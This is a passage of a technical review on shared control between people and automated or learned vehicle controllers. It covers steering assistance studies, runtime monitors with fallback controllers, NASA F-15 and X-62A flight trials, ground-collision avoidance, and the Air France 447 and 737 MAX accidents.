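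He claims that no other approach can do better. This is true only if the probabilities are right, and he acknowledges that the full distribution is not known in advance. A learned policy that mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking may give the true lane a probability close to 0. The car would then treat an attentive driver who corrects it like the startled one.

### Forces on the steering wheel

With haptic shared control, the car can also hit the crate, because the steering wheel stays straight if the motor and the person push equally hard in opposite directions. But the person can feel the motor's resistance and either push harder or give way. If the motor is limited to 2 newton-metres (N·m), a person who applies 4 N·m overpowers it.

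*Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments by Mulder, Abbink and Boer in which a continuous torque helped drivers follow a path more accurately. One of these studies tested young, experienced drivers on bends. The benefit applies to standard manoeuvres, in which the driver and the motor normally aim for much the same path. It provides little evidence about drivers who have to overpower a motor steering the wrong way.

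### Blocking the person's worst commands

A filter can leave the person's command alone unless it opposes the machine's solution. Broad, Abraham and colleagues (2020), in *Data-driven Koopman Operators for Model-based Shared Control of Human-Machine Systems*, use this rule:

if u_h · u_c ≥ 0, apply u_h; otherwise apply nothing

The dot product multiplies the matching parts of the two commands and adds the results, so it is negative when the commands point in broadly opposite directions. The machine contributes no command of its own. Broad and colleagues chose this lenient rule because users of assistive robots disagree about how much help they want.

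The filter fails with the crate because it blocks the person's command to steer left without replacing it, so the car continues straight ahead. Broad and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can leave a machine with no control input.

In a test of the filter, sixteen people had to bring a simulated lunar lander upright and almost motionless into a target circle. The software learned a model of the lander's responses from recorded flights and used it to calculate its own solution. People succeeded in about one trial in ten without help, and the filter raised their success rate significantly. It made no detectable difference whether the recorded flights came from the same person, three other novices or an expert, which makes sense because the lander's physics are the same for everyone.

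An earlier study, *Learning Models for Shared Control of Human-Machine Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2018), provides weaker evidence. Sixteen other people used a filter based on a simpler linear model, and their success rate did not rise significantly. Their successful flights were faster and shorter, but that comparison excludes failed flights.

*Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) added a rule that would help with the crate. When the lander gets too close to an obstacle, the machine's command replaces the person's. The machine is designed only to keep the lander stable and clear of obstacles, and the person decides where to go. Twenty people flew in open space, past moving obstacles and through a narrow passage. They completed 96.0% of trials safely with assistance and 38.5% without it. In open space,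 however, successful flights took longer with assistance, averaging 27.0 seconds compared with 15.5 seconds without it.

Half of the participants flew with assistance first, and they later did better without it than people who had started unassisted. In the narrow passage, they succeeded in 18% of unassisted trials, compared with none for the other group. Broad and colleagues conclude that assisted practice builds skill. But the group that started with assistance had had more practice by the time it flew unassisted. Testing whether assistance helps people learn would require comparing assisted practice with the same amount of unassisted practice.

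### A learned assistant that stays close to the person's command

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an assistant with Q-learning to estimate the value Q of each possible action. The assistant discards poor actions and then chooses the remaining one closest to the person's command. It keeps an action if:

Q − Q_min ≥ (1 − α)·(Q_max − Q_min)

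Q_min and Q_max are the values of the worst and best actions available, and α is the tolerance, which ranges from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the assistant always takes the action it rates highest, and at α = 1 it always carries out the person's command.

Suppose the assistant values steering right at 9, steering left at 8 and driving straight into the crate at −11. With α at 0.6, an action must be valued at least 8 units above the worst action to be allowed. Left and right both qualify, so the car follows the person's command to go left. If the learned values are accurate, the car avoids the crate without any averaging.

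Oddly, the rule's standard depends on the worst available action. Passing dangerously close to the crate might have a value of 0, which is 11 units better than hitting it, so the assistant would allow it. If the worst available action had a value of −1, the assistant would not allow the same close pass.

#### Simulated pilots and real ones

Reddy and colleagues first tested the assistant on simulated pilots in a lunar lander game. The assistant could not see the landing site and had to work it out from the pilot's commands.

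| Simulated pilot | Landed alone | Landed with assistant | Crashed alone | Crashed with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: repeats its last action 85% of the time | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Error-prone: acts at random 30% of the time | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Uses only the side thrusters, towards the site | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |
| None | – | 3% | – | 16% |

The assistant was much better at preventing crashes than at completing landings. With the slow pilot, the share of flights that ended in neither a crash nor a successful landing rose from 10% to 53%.

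An assistant's performance also depends on which pilot it trained with. An assistant trained with the slow pilot landed 31 of 100 flights with that pilot but none with the pilot that used only the side thrusters. Unlike the physical model behind the filter, this assistant has to learn what a pilot's commands mean, and the same command may mean different things from different kinds of pilot.

Twelve people then played an easier version of the game with α at 0.6, for 30 rounds alone and 30 with an assistant adjusted to their play. Every participant landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the assistant. Participants and the assistant together also landed more often than the assistant alone, but they crashed more often because some of the human influence that made landings possible also caused crashes. Participants found the assistant helpful but somewhat inconsistent,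 and too aggressive in slowing the descent to keep the lander stable.

In a small study with a real drone, four people had to land it on a pad with the camera facing a chosen object. They rarely reached the pad alone and did clearly better with the assistant. However, Reddy and colleagues set α to 1 whenever the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so under their formula the person's command always went through unchanged, and the assistant flew only when the person let go of the keys. People typically turned the camera first and then left the landing to the assistant. The drone study is therefore better evidence for trading control than for combining commands.

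Later designs changed what the assistant learns to achieve. *AvE* (2020) rewards it for "empowerment", which means keeping the vehicle in states where actions strongly affect what happens next. This raised the landing rates of simulated pilots. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) leaves the person's goal out of the assistant's reward, so the assistant learns only general aims. Both designs still depend on accurate learned values. *Robot Trajectron V2* still describes the primary challenge in planning for shared control as coordinating with people who may follow any of several routes.

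### Handing control back gradually

Shared control can also be a temporary stage while a person takes control back. Lv and colleagues tested this in a real car with 26 drivers, who read the news on a phone while the car drove itself at 10 metres per second. When asked, they put the phone down and took over the steering, either on a bend or at the start of a lane change.

The car monitored each driver's attention and arm stiffness, and raised the driver's permitted share of control from 30% to 60% and then to 90 or 100%. The steering wheel first guided the driver's hands and later made only small corrections. In the comparison condition, the autopilot's torque faded at 2.5 N·m per second once the driver took hold. Drivers on the bend applied about 0.9 N·m on average, and an autopilot torque of that size would have faded out in under 0.4 seconds, making the transfer almost immediate.

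| Task | Takeover time, fast fade | Takeover time, gradual transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Bend | 8.0 s | 4.4 s |
| Lane change | 7.9 s | 4.4 s |

These times are longer than most in the simulator studies because timing stopped only when the driver was steering steadily. Both differences are statistically significant. Lv and colleagues report a 51% reduction on the bend, but their averages give 45%.

The "permitted share" is not a weight in the combined command. During the gradual transfer, the automation calculates the torque needed to follow the lane and supplies whatever the driver and the guidance do not:

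automation's torque = needed torque − driver's torque − guidance torque

The three torques always add up to the needed torque, so in principle the car follows the lane however badly the driver steers. With the gradual transfer, the car's turning rate varied less between drivers, but this would follow from the equations even if the drivers had not improved.

The takeover times are better evidence, because a takeover was complete only when the driver had supplied between 90% and 100% of the needed torque for 1.5 seconds. But the guidance aimed to bring the driver's torque to its permitted share, so it pushed drivers towards the target used to define a completed takeover. The measurements also ended with the takeover, so the experiment shows that guidance helps drivers reach the right torque sooner, but not that they steer better once the guidance stops. Lv and colleagues tested no emergencies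 and assumed that the automation still worked.

#### A platoon of cars

*Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies cars that exchange radio messages and can follow one another at gaps of only half a second. A driver who takes over at such a short gap may brake hard in alarm. The paper proposes a controller that blends the driver's acceleration command with the machine's, and plans its own commands using a model of how the driver will react.

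A platoon is "string stable" if disturbances shrink from each car to the next. If each car multiplies a change in the gap by 1.1, the change is 2.6 times as large after ten cars. A factor of 0.9 would reduce it to about a third. In the simulations, the platoon stayed string stable only while the human share was below 32.7%. When the front vehicle braked hard, the platoon avoided collisions as long as the share was below 40%.

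These limits come from a simulation with modelled drivers, so the exact percentages may not apply to real ones. The study also measures "perceived safety" by the range of the cars' acceleration rather than by people's reports. The result is a problem for gradual transfer, because a driver who ends up with full control must pass through every share above 32.7%, where disturbances grow. Raising the share slowly makes the change smoother, but the car would probably also have to open a larger gap before the driver took full control.

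#### For and against a gradual transfer

A gradual transfer avoids a sudden change in how strongly the vehicle responds. Raising λ from 0.3 to 1 at once, as in the earlier handback example, could start an oscillation. Stopping at 0.6 and 0.9 along the way would be gentler, but the first step would still double the effect of each steering movement, which is slightly more than the person in that example could tolerate. Stopping at 0.45 and 0.67 instead would raise the effect by about half at each step, although the driver would still need time to adapt after each one.

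Gradual transfer also keeps the person active, which may help them notice problems, since people in control detected some failures faster than people who were only monitoring. But the person and the machine may work against each other. Suppose a driver wants to stay 40 centimetres left of the lane's centre to keep away from a lorry, while the machine steers for the centre. If their commands have equal weight and their corrections are equally strong, the car settles 20 centimetres left of centre, where the driver is still steering left and the machine right. If the machine then stops steering, the driver's correction is suddenly unopposed and the car moves left.

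Drivers may also not know how much control they have. Most operators in the ground-robot experiment missed a complete change of control, so drivers could easily miss a change from 30% to 60%. Lv and colleagues asked their drivers whether the gradual transfer felt different and whether it was pleasant, but not whether they knew who was in control. Drivers can also misjudge their own steering. If the automation corrects every mistake, the car stays in its lane and the driver has no reason to think anything is wrong.

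The reason for the handback may matter more than these points. When a car is about to leave the motorway and its automation still works, there is time to transfer control gradually, and the machine's remaining share of control does little harm. But if a policy is following a tar seam by mistake, a four-second transfer leaves it with part of the steering, and the car may cross the line in two seconds. A driver who starts an override therefore needs full authority at once, even though the sudden change makes the car harder to steer.

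## Flight trials and simulations of controllers with limited authority

An override comes too late if the person needs longer to act than the failure allows. Engineers can therefore limit what a learned controller can do before anyone steps in. They can cap the size or rate of its commands, or let it act freely inside a set of states from which a verified fallback controller can still recover.

### Capping commands

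A fixed cap restricts good commands as well as bad ones. This is a serious drawback for a controller meant to cope with damage, because coping may require large commands.

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme added neural networks to the flight controls of a modified F-15 fighter. They corrected the commands of the normal control laws, and their weights kept changing in flight. The networks ran on a single processor without a backup, so a fault could drive a control surface to its limit and hold it there.

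*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes two safeguards. One was a monitor that disconnected the networks when the aircraft exceeded a limit, for example on acceleration. In a simulated fault that pitched the nose up, the monitor tripped at 6 g (six times the force of gravity), but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

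The second safeguard, a "floating limiter", restricts how long a command can keep moving in one direction. The software keeps a slowly moving window around the networks' command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the actuators allow. A command that keeps moving the same way reaches the edge and can then move only as fast as the window. At that point the networks stop learning. If the command stays at the edge for a set time, 0.1 seconds for pitch, the aircraft reverts to its conventional control laws. With this limiter, acceleration in the same simulated fault peaked at about 2.3 g.

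The floating limiter sometimes disconnected networks that were working properly. In a few simulated manoeuvres, it did so almost as soon as they engaged. This happened mostly with the largest damage, when the aircraft needed the networks most. Larson and colleagues avoided this in their simulations by replacing preprogrammed stick movements with a human pilot's recorded ones.

### Letting the fallback controller set the boundary

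A cap on a controller's authority is the same wherever the vehicle is, but a hard left turn that is harmless in open sky may be fatal beside a mountain. The Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha, makes the limit depend on the situation. It combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a runtime monitor that switches between them.

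Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". The monitor only has to establish that the simple controller could still cope with the result of a command, even if it cannot establish whether the command is correct.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety limit, from recoverable states, from which the fallback controller can keep the system within recoverable states from then on. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because no controller can stop the car in time.

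A typical monitor repeats these steps many times a second:

1. It measures the vehicle's state and reads the learned controller's proposed command.
2. It predicts the state at the next check if the vehicle carries out that command.
3. It tests whether the fallback controller could still recover from the predicted state.
4. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it gives control to the fallback controller.
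5. It returns control to the learned controller when a release condition is met.

The release condition can simply be that the vehicle is back inside the recoverable set. A "latched" monitor uses a stricter condition to keep control from switching back and forth, as ThriftyDAgger does. Another type of monitor, a safety filter, makes the smallest change to the learned controller's command that keeps the vehicle safe, instead of switching controllers.

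Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example from airline service. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older and simpler 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

For step 3, engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance or have the monitor simulate the fallback manoeuvre during operation. Calculating it in advance saves computing time, but for complicated vehicles the calculation tends to be intractable or to yield a set much smaller than the true one. Simulating the manoeuvre works better in a changing environment, but the predictions become less accurate further into the future.

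Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the monitor and fallback controller again when they change the main controller. This partly solves the problem of software updates that retrain a policy, but it does not help if the monitor gets the state wrong. If the monitor on the lane-following car relies on the same vision network as the policy, both may misclassify the tar seam as a lane marking, and the monitor will not intervene.

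Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that the fallback controller can stop working if a physical failure changes how the vehicle responds. A cautious fallback controller with a small recoverable set also leaves the learned controller little room to act. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge this room for mobile robots by letting the monitor choose among several fallback controllers. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when a policy trained by copying demonstrations was in control.

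### Where a drone has to switch

A drone flies towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is:

distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, a is the braking deceleration and t is the delay before braking starts. The braking itself takes 10 metres, and the delay depends on who takes control.

| Who brakes | Delay | Distance covered before braking | Total distance |
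|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback controller | 0.1 s | 1 m | 11 m |
| Person | 2 s | 20 m | 30 m |
| Slow person | 5.8 s | 58 m | 68 m |

The delay in the last row is the one that one driver in a hundred exceeded in the earlier example of takeover times.

If the learned controller fails 20 metres from the wall, a person can't stop the drone in time, but the fallback controller can. In a sudden failure, the fallback controller should therefore take control first, and the person should take over once the drone has stopped. If the designer relies on the person instead, the drone has to stay at least 30 metres from every wall or fly more slowly. To stop within 11 metres after a two-second delay, it could fly no faster than about 4.5 m/s.

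With early warning, the drone can ask the person first. A request sent 60 metres from the wall leaves three seconds more than the two the person needs. If no answer comes, the fallback controller can still act at 11 metres.

In practice, the switch has to happen further from the wall. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller may be accelerating the drone towards the wall at 5 m/s². In the worst case, the drone accelerates for 0.2 seconds before braking starts and needs 14.2 metres to stop. If a physical failure such as a damaged rotor halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the drone hits the wall at about 7 m/s when the fallback controller takes over at 11 metres.

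Stopping also has to be safe. An aeroplane can't hover as a drone can, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest ending its fallback manoeuvre with a safe circling path.

### The F-15 flights

Between 2006 and 2008, NASA flew the F-15's networks with simulated faults. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports tests in which the software froze the left half of the horizontal tail, which controls both pitch and roll. Pulling the stick then produced half the expected pitching force and a strong roll.

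Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, both with the networks on and with them off. They used the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10, to rate how easily they could hold position. Both gave the undamaged aircraft a 2.

| Position of the frozen tail surface | Pilot A, networks off | Pilot A, networks on | Pilot B, networks off | Pilot B, networks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
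| Normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 2 degrees from normal | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 4 degrees from normal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 4 for roll |

The networks generally improved the pitch response. In one test they also reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%, and Pilot A said the aircraft felt less sluggish. But Pilot B experienced roll oscillations in two of his three tests with the networks on.

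Pilots and adaptive controllers can provoke such oscillations in each other. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced this case to particular network weights. One weight, which fed roll information into the pitch commands, reduced an unwanted pitching motion but distorted the roll response. Raising a second weight to its permitted limit restored a normal response in their mathematical model of the aircraft.

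A safety measure kept the network from raising the second weight. The engineers had made the network ignore errors below a threshold so that it would not learn from trivial ones, and the roll errors stayed below that threshold even during the oscillation. Lowering the threshold would let the network respond but could make it too sensitive. Another limit, a cap on a different weight, may also have held back the improvement in pitch.

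The three faults should have felt almost the same to fly, because the frozen surface changed the aircraft's response in nearly the same way each time. The ratings differed because the controller's weights settled at different values in each flight. A single test of such a controller therefore shows how it behaves with only one of the sets of weights it could learn.

The pilots were also adapting. Pilot A's rating with the networks off improved from 5 to 3 on his second attempt, and the pilots had unconsciously started moving the stick diagonally to offset the roll. This left less for the networks to improve and may have changed what the networks learned. Bosworth mentions this interaction between pilot and network adaptation in a NASA summary of the flights. He adds that turbulence did not harm the learning and that the safety monitors disconnected the networks only after very aggressive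 pilot inputs.

NASA later revised the networks' inputs and learning rules. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, findings from 2009 showed significant advances since the project began. The aircraft was retired in January of that year.

### Learned policies in the X-62A

Learned policies have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, directly rather than correcting a conventional controller as the F-15's networks did. Safety pilots on board were ready to disconnect the policies. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in April 2024 that the aircraft had made 21 such test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The safety pilots did not have to disconnect the policy during the dogfights.

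According to DARPA, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who waited until then to judge whether the policy would turn away could hardly have taken over in time. The flights show that learned policies can fly such manoeuvres in a real aircraft, but they provide little evidence about how well a safety pilot can recover the aircraft when a policy fails at close range.

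### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System uses the same arrangement with a person in place of the learned controller. The pilot flies an F-16 freely, and if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the software takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Hobbs and Li point out that the system involves no machine learning.

Its designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". The software therefore waits until after a pilot would have pulled up. A pilot who is deliberately flying low should never notice it, and if it does act, the pilot has almost certainly missed the danger. Avoiding needless interventions helps keep pilots willing to use the system. In one study that Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot said that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn it off.

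In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft's software pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its average rate of descent, it would have hit the ground in about three more seconds. Handing control back to the pilot could not have worked, because he could not respond.

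The system entered service in 2014, and Hobbs and Li credited it in 2023 with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. This is stronger evidence than a staged trial, since the emergencies were real and nobody had prepared for them. But the count leaves out needless pull-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The success also depends on a task that suits a monitor well, because the hazard is the ground and one simple manoeuvre usually avoids it. A car in traffic has no single manoeuvre that is nearly always safe.

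### Learned components inside robust controllers

Recent research combines the two controllers' commands instead of switching completely from one to the other. Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, trained a policy to recover a simulated F-18 from a spin. They added a sliding-mode controller, a designed controller that pushes firmly against any departure from the desired motion:

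u = u_learned + ζ·u_robust

The authority factor ζ scales only the robust controller. The learned policy always keeps its full weight, which it would not in the weighted average used in shared control. Sayyed and Sinha set ζ to 1 when any of three attitude angles is more than 0.05 radians (2.9 degrees) from its target, and to 0 when all three are close to their targets. The learned policy therefore acts alone only near the end of a recovery.

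Their proof of stability requires that:

ζ·ε > δ + d

Here ε measures the robust controller's minimum push, δ is the largest error of the learned policy and d is the largest outside disturbance. If ε is 3, δ is 1.5 and d is 1, the condition holds when ζ is 1. When ζ is 0, the left side is 0 and the condition fails. Switching the robust controller off near the target therefore violates Sayyed and Sinha's own condition, although they argue that it does not. The switch back to ζ = 1 once the error grows protects the aircraft there. The proof also leaves out the limits on how far the control surfaces can move, although a spin recovery may need their full range.

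In simulation, the combined controller recovered from the spin almost as fast as the learned policy alone, and the robust controller alone took about 8 to 10 seconds longer. The combined controller also moved the control surfaces more smoothly than the policy alone. Adding the robust controller reduced overshoot even when the policy was only partly trained.

Sayyed and Sinha then ran 1,000 simulations of the combined controller, starting from random flight conditions. The final angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, was mostly within half a degree of its target. These simulations varied the starting conditions but not the aircraft's aerodynamics or the outside disturbances. The results also come from a single training run. The policy flying alone lacked the combined controller's safety filter, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the robust controller.

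Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, limit a network by restricting the information it receives. Their controller for a four-rotor drone adds the network's output to the command of a stabilising controller. The network receives the planned path and the difference between the drone's measured state and the state a mathematical model predicted. If the model is exact, that difference contains only outside disturbances such as gusts. The network's commands then can't affect its later inputs through the drone's motion, so they can't start a growing oscillation.

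When the model is inexact, some of the network's output feeds back into its input. Suppose each unit of output adds 0.2 units to the next difference. The effect then shrinks by 20% each cycle if the network responds with 4 units of output per unit of difference, but grows by 20% if it responds with 6. Pries and Ryll therefore say that the design must limit the network's sensitivity when the model is inexact. They trained the network entirely in simulation and also flew it on a real drone.

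### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

The limits described so far apply mainly to the learned controller. Aircraft makers disagree about whether software should also limit the pilot. On Airbus aircraft with electronic flight controls, the software normally enforces hard limits, such as 2.5 g or a bank angle of 67 degrees, which the pilot can't exceed however far they move the stick. Boeing uses soft limits on the 777. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed it.

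The argument for soft limits is that an emergency may justify damaging the aircraft. Airliners must withstand 2.5 g without permanent damage and 3.75 g without breaking. Suppose an airliner is in a 30-degree dive at 200 m/s. Levelling out takes about 360 metres of height at 2.5 g and about 220 metres at 3.5 g. If the ground is 300 metres below, the pilot must be able to exceed the 2.5 g limit to avoid a crash. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines 747 reached about 5 g while recovering from a dive over the Pacific, and landed the damaged aircraft.

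The argument for hard limits is that they let pilots make the strongest manoeuvre allowed without hesitating. A pilot who fears breaking the wings may pull too gently at first. The diving airliner loses 100 metres of height per second, so 1.5 seconds of hesitation cancels the benefit of the extra 1 g. Hard limits can also prevent some emergencies, since a pilot who can't bank past 67 degrees is less likely to enter a steep dive.

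Hard limits depend more on correct sensor readings than limits the pilot can override. If a sensor wrongly indicates that the aircraft is about to stall, the software may push the nose down, and a pilot who knows the reading is wrong can't override it just by pulling harder. Airbus aircraft compare several sensors and drop some of the limits when the readings disagree, but this doesn't help if most of the sensors fail in the same way. Software that acts on a false reading can be dangerous even without hard limits, as the 737 MAX accidents showed.

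The argument for soft limits is that the pilot may know something the software doesn't. It is much weaker for a learned controller, which usually uses the same sensors as the monitor. A designer can therefore give the learned controller hard limits and the pilot soft ones without contradiction.

### What a few flights can show

Flight trials are a good way to expose problems that nobody predicted. The F-15 engineers had not expected their error threshold to stop the network from correcting a roll oscillation. Engineers can also use trials to check simulations. The F-15's measured responses mostly matched the mathematical model, so the engineers had reason to trust it when they looked for the cause of the oscillation.

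Flight trials provide much less evidence about rare failures. If the X-62A had made all 21 flights with one unchanged policy and without a dangerous failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. DARPA reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights, so the flights did not all test the same controller. Commercial aviation requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this through flight testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

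Trials with test pilots also make a learned controller look easier to supervise than it would be for other people, because test pilots know which faults to expect and can try them more than once. An airline pilot may meet the same fault only once in a career, and without warning.

A runtime monitor makes a low accident rate easier to verify, because engineers can trigger the monitor on purpose. Suppose a learned controller needs rescuing once in 100 hours, and the monitor and fallback controller fail in one rescue out of 10,000. Accidents then happen about once in a million hours. Verifying the rescue failure rate takes about 30,000 successful rescues, which is feasible in simulation. Larson and colleagues inserted a fault every half second of a simulated manoeuvre, so 20 seconds of flying gave 40 tests. But the result applies only to the kinds of fault the engineers thought to insert, and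 verifying a rate of one accident in a billion hours would take a thousand times as many tests.

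## Accidents and field data from deployed systems

In a real accident, the people in control did not know that a failure was coming and could get hurt, two conditions that simulator experiments reproduce poorly. But investigators can't repeat a flight with a different display or a better-trained crew, so they can usually establish what happened more firmly than why. Accident records also leave out failures that people caught in time, because a driver who corrects the system's mistake has no reason to report it.

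The next two cases involve aircraft without learned controllers. They are relevant because the crews had little time and misleading information when they had to take control from automation that had stopped working properly.

### Air France 447: a sudden handback

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at about 35,000 feet with the autopilot on. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. When ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the speed readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft crashed into the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

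| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One co-pilot takes the controls |
| 11 s | The other says they have lost the speed readings |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 4 min 23 s | The recording ends |

The pilots had no time to prepare before they got control back. Until then, the autopilot had controlled the flight path and the flight control software had protected the aircraft against stalling. When the speed readings disagreed, the software dropped that protection, and the aircraft responded to the stick in roll differently from what the co-pilot was used to. He moved the stick almost from stop to stop in roll and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The crossover model predicts large corrections like these when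 someone responds too strongly to an unfamiliar machine, but turbulence and surprise could also explain them.

Within a minute, the aircraft had left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally. The crew had noticed the problem quickly but did not understand it. Neither co-pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which begins with holding a suitable pitch and thrust. Neither had practised that procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. Their displays showed no clear message that the speed readings disagreed.

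The stall warning also misled the pilots. It depended on the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, and the software treated that angle as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped as the stall deepened. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the angle became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice he reacted by pulling the nose back up. A runtime monitor for a learned controller could mislead people in the same way if it goes silent when its inputs fail, because people normally take silence to mean that all is well.

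The two co-pilots also took control from each other without announcing it. After about a minute and a half, the one on the left took priority, and the other took it back almost immediately. Each had what Mercier and colleagues call preemption, but not a control guarantee.

A learned controller that loses its camera view in fog could cause a similar handback. The A330's autopilot at least disconnected when its readings became unreliable, but a policy following a tar seam would keep steering.

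### The 737 MAX: authority that came back

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which acted only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor indicated that the wings met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on their control wheels. If the sensor still indicated too steep an angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

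Boeing originally limited each MCAS movement to 0.6 degrees. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees, but kept the 0.6-degree limit at high speed. JATR (2019), a review by aviation authorities from several countries, describes MCAS as having evolved from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

The higher limit made the pilots' reaction time matter much more. MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second, so it reached the lower limit of 0.6 degrees in 2.2 seconds. The stabiliser therefore moved equally far whether a pilot took three seconds to respond or ten. With the limit at 2.5 degrees, it moved 0.8 degrees in three seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in ten. Boeing's safety assessment assumed a response within three seconds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*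 describes a 2012 email about a simulator session in which Boeing pilots took more than ten seconds to react to a faulty MCAS activation.

The limit also applied to each activation, not to the total movement. If MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilots undo only 2 degrees each time, the stabiliser is 2 degrees out of position after four activations. A cap on each command therefore protects people only if the controller can't repeat the command indefinitely.

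#### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave an angle-of-attack reading about 21 degrees too high. The crew had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the manuals and training. From take-off they also had to deal with a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain pulled on the control column within two seconds of the first activation, but he did not use the trim switches, which addressed the cause, until ten seconds after it began. Many simulator studies count the first input as the takeover, which would make his response to the cause look five times as fast as it was.

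The captain kept the aircraft under control for several minutes by repeatedly trimming the nose up. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer had been busy looking for a checklist and didn't have the knowledge the captain had built up by flying. He trimmed too little, and within a minute of when he said he had control, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. All 189 people on board died.

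The same aircraft had flown the day before with the same sensor fault and a different crew. That crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches and landed safely. A crew could therefore recover from the fault, but the two flights can't show which difference between the crews mattered most. One difference was that the earlier crew had talked to an engineer about the aircraft's faults before take-off.

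#### Ethiopian Airlines 302

When an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX had a similar fault on 10 March 2019, the crew knew about the cutout switches and apparently used them after the second activation. This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser where MCAS had moved it. The switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, so the crew had to keep pulling hard on the column to stay level.

The flight data show two brief trim commands from the pilots about half a minute before the crash, so the electric trim was probably back on. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again. All 157 people on board died. The override had removed the automation's authority along with the crew's best means of correcting what the automation had already done.

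#### The pilot in the safety assessment

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, relieve the forces on the column at once and follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. It therefore classified a faulty activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". A more severe classification would have required a more rigorous analysis and probably more than one sensor, so Boeing's optimism about pilots helped to justify a less reliable design.

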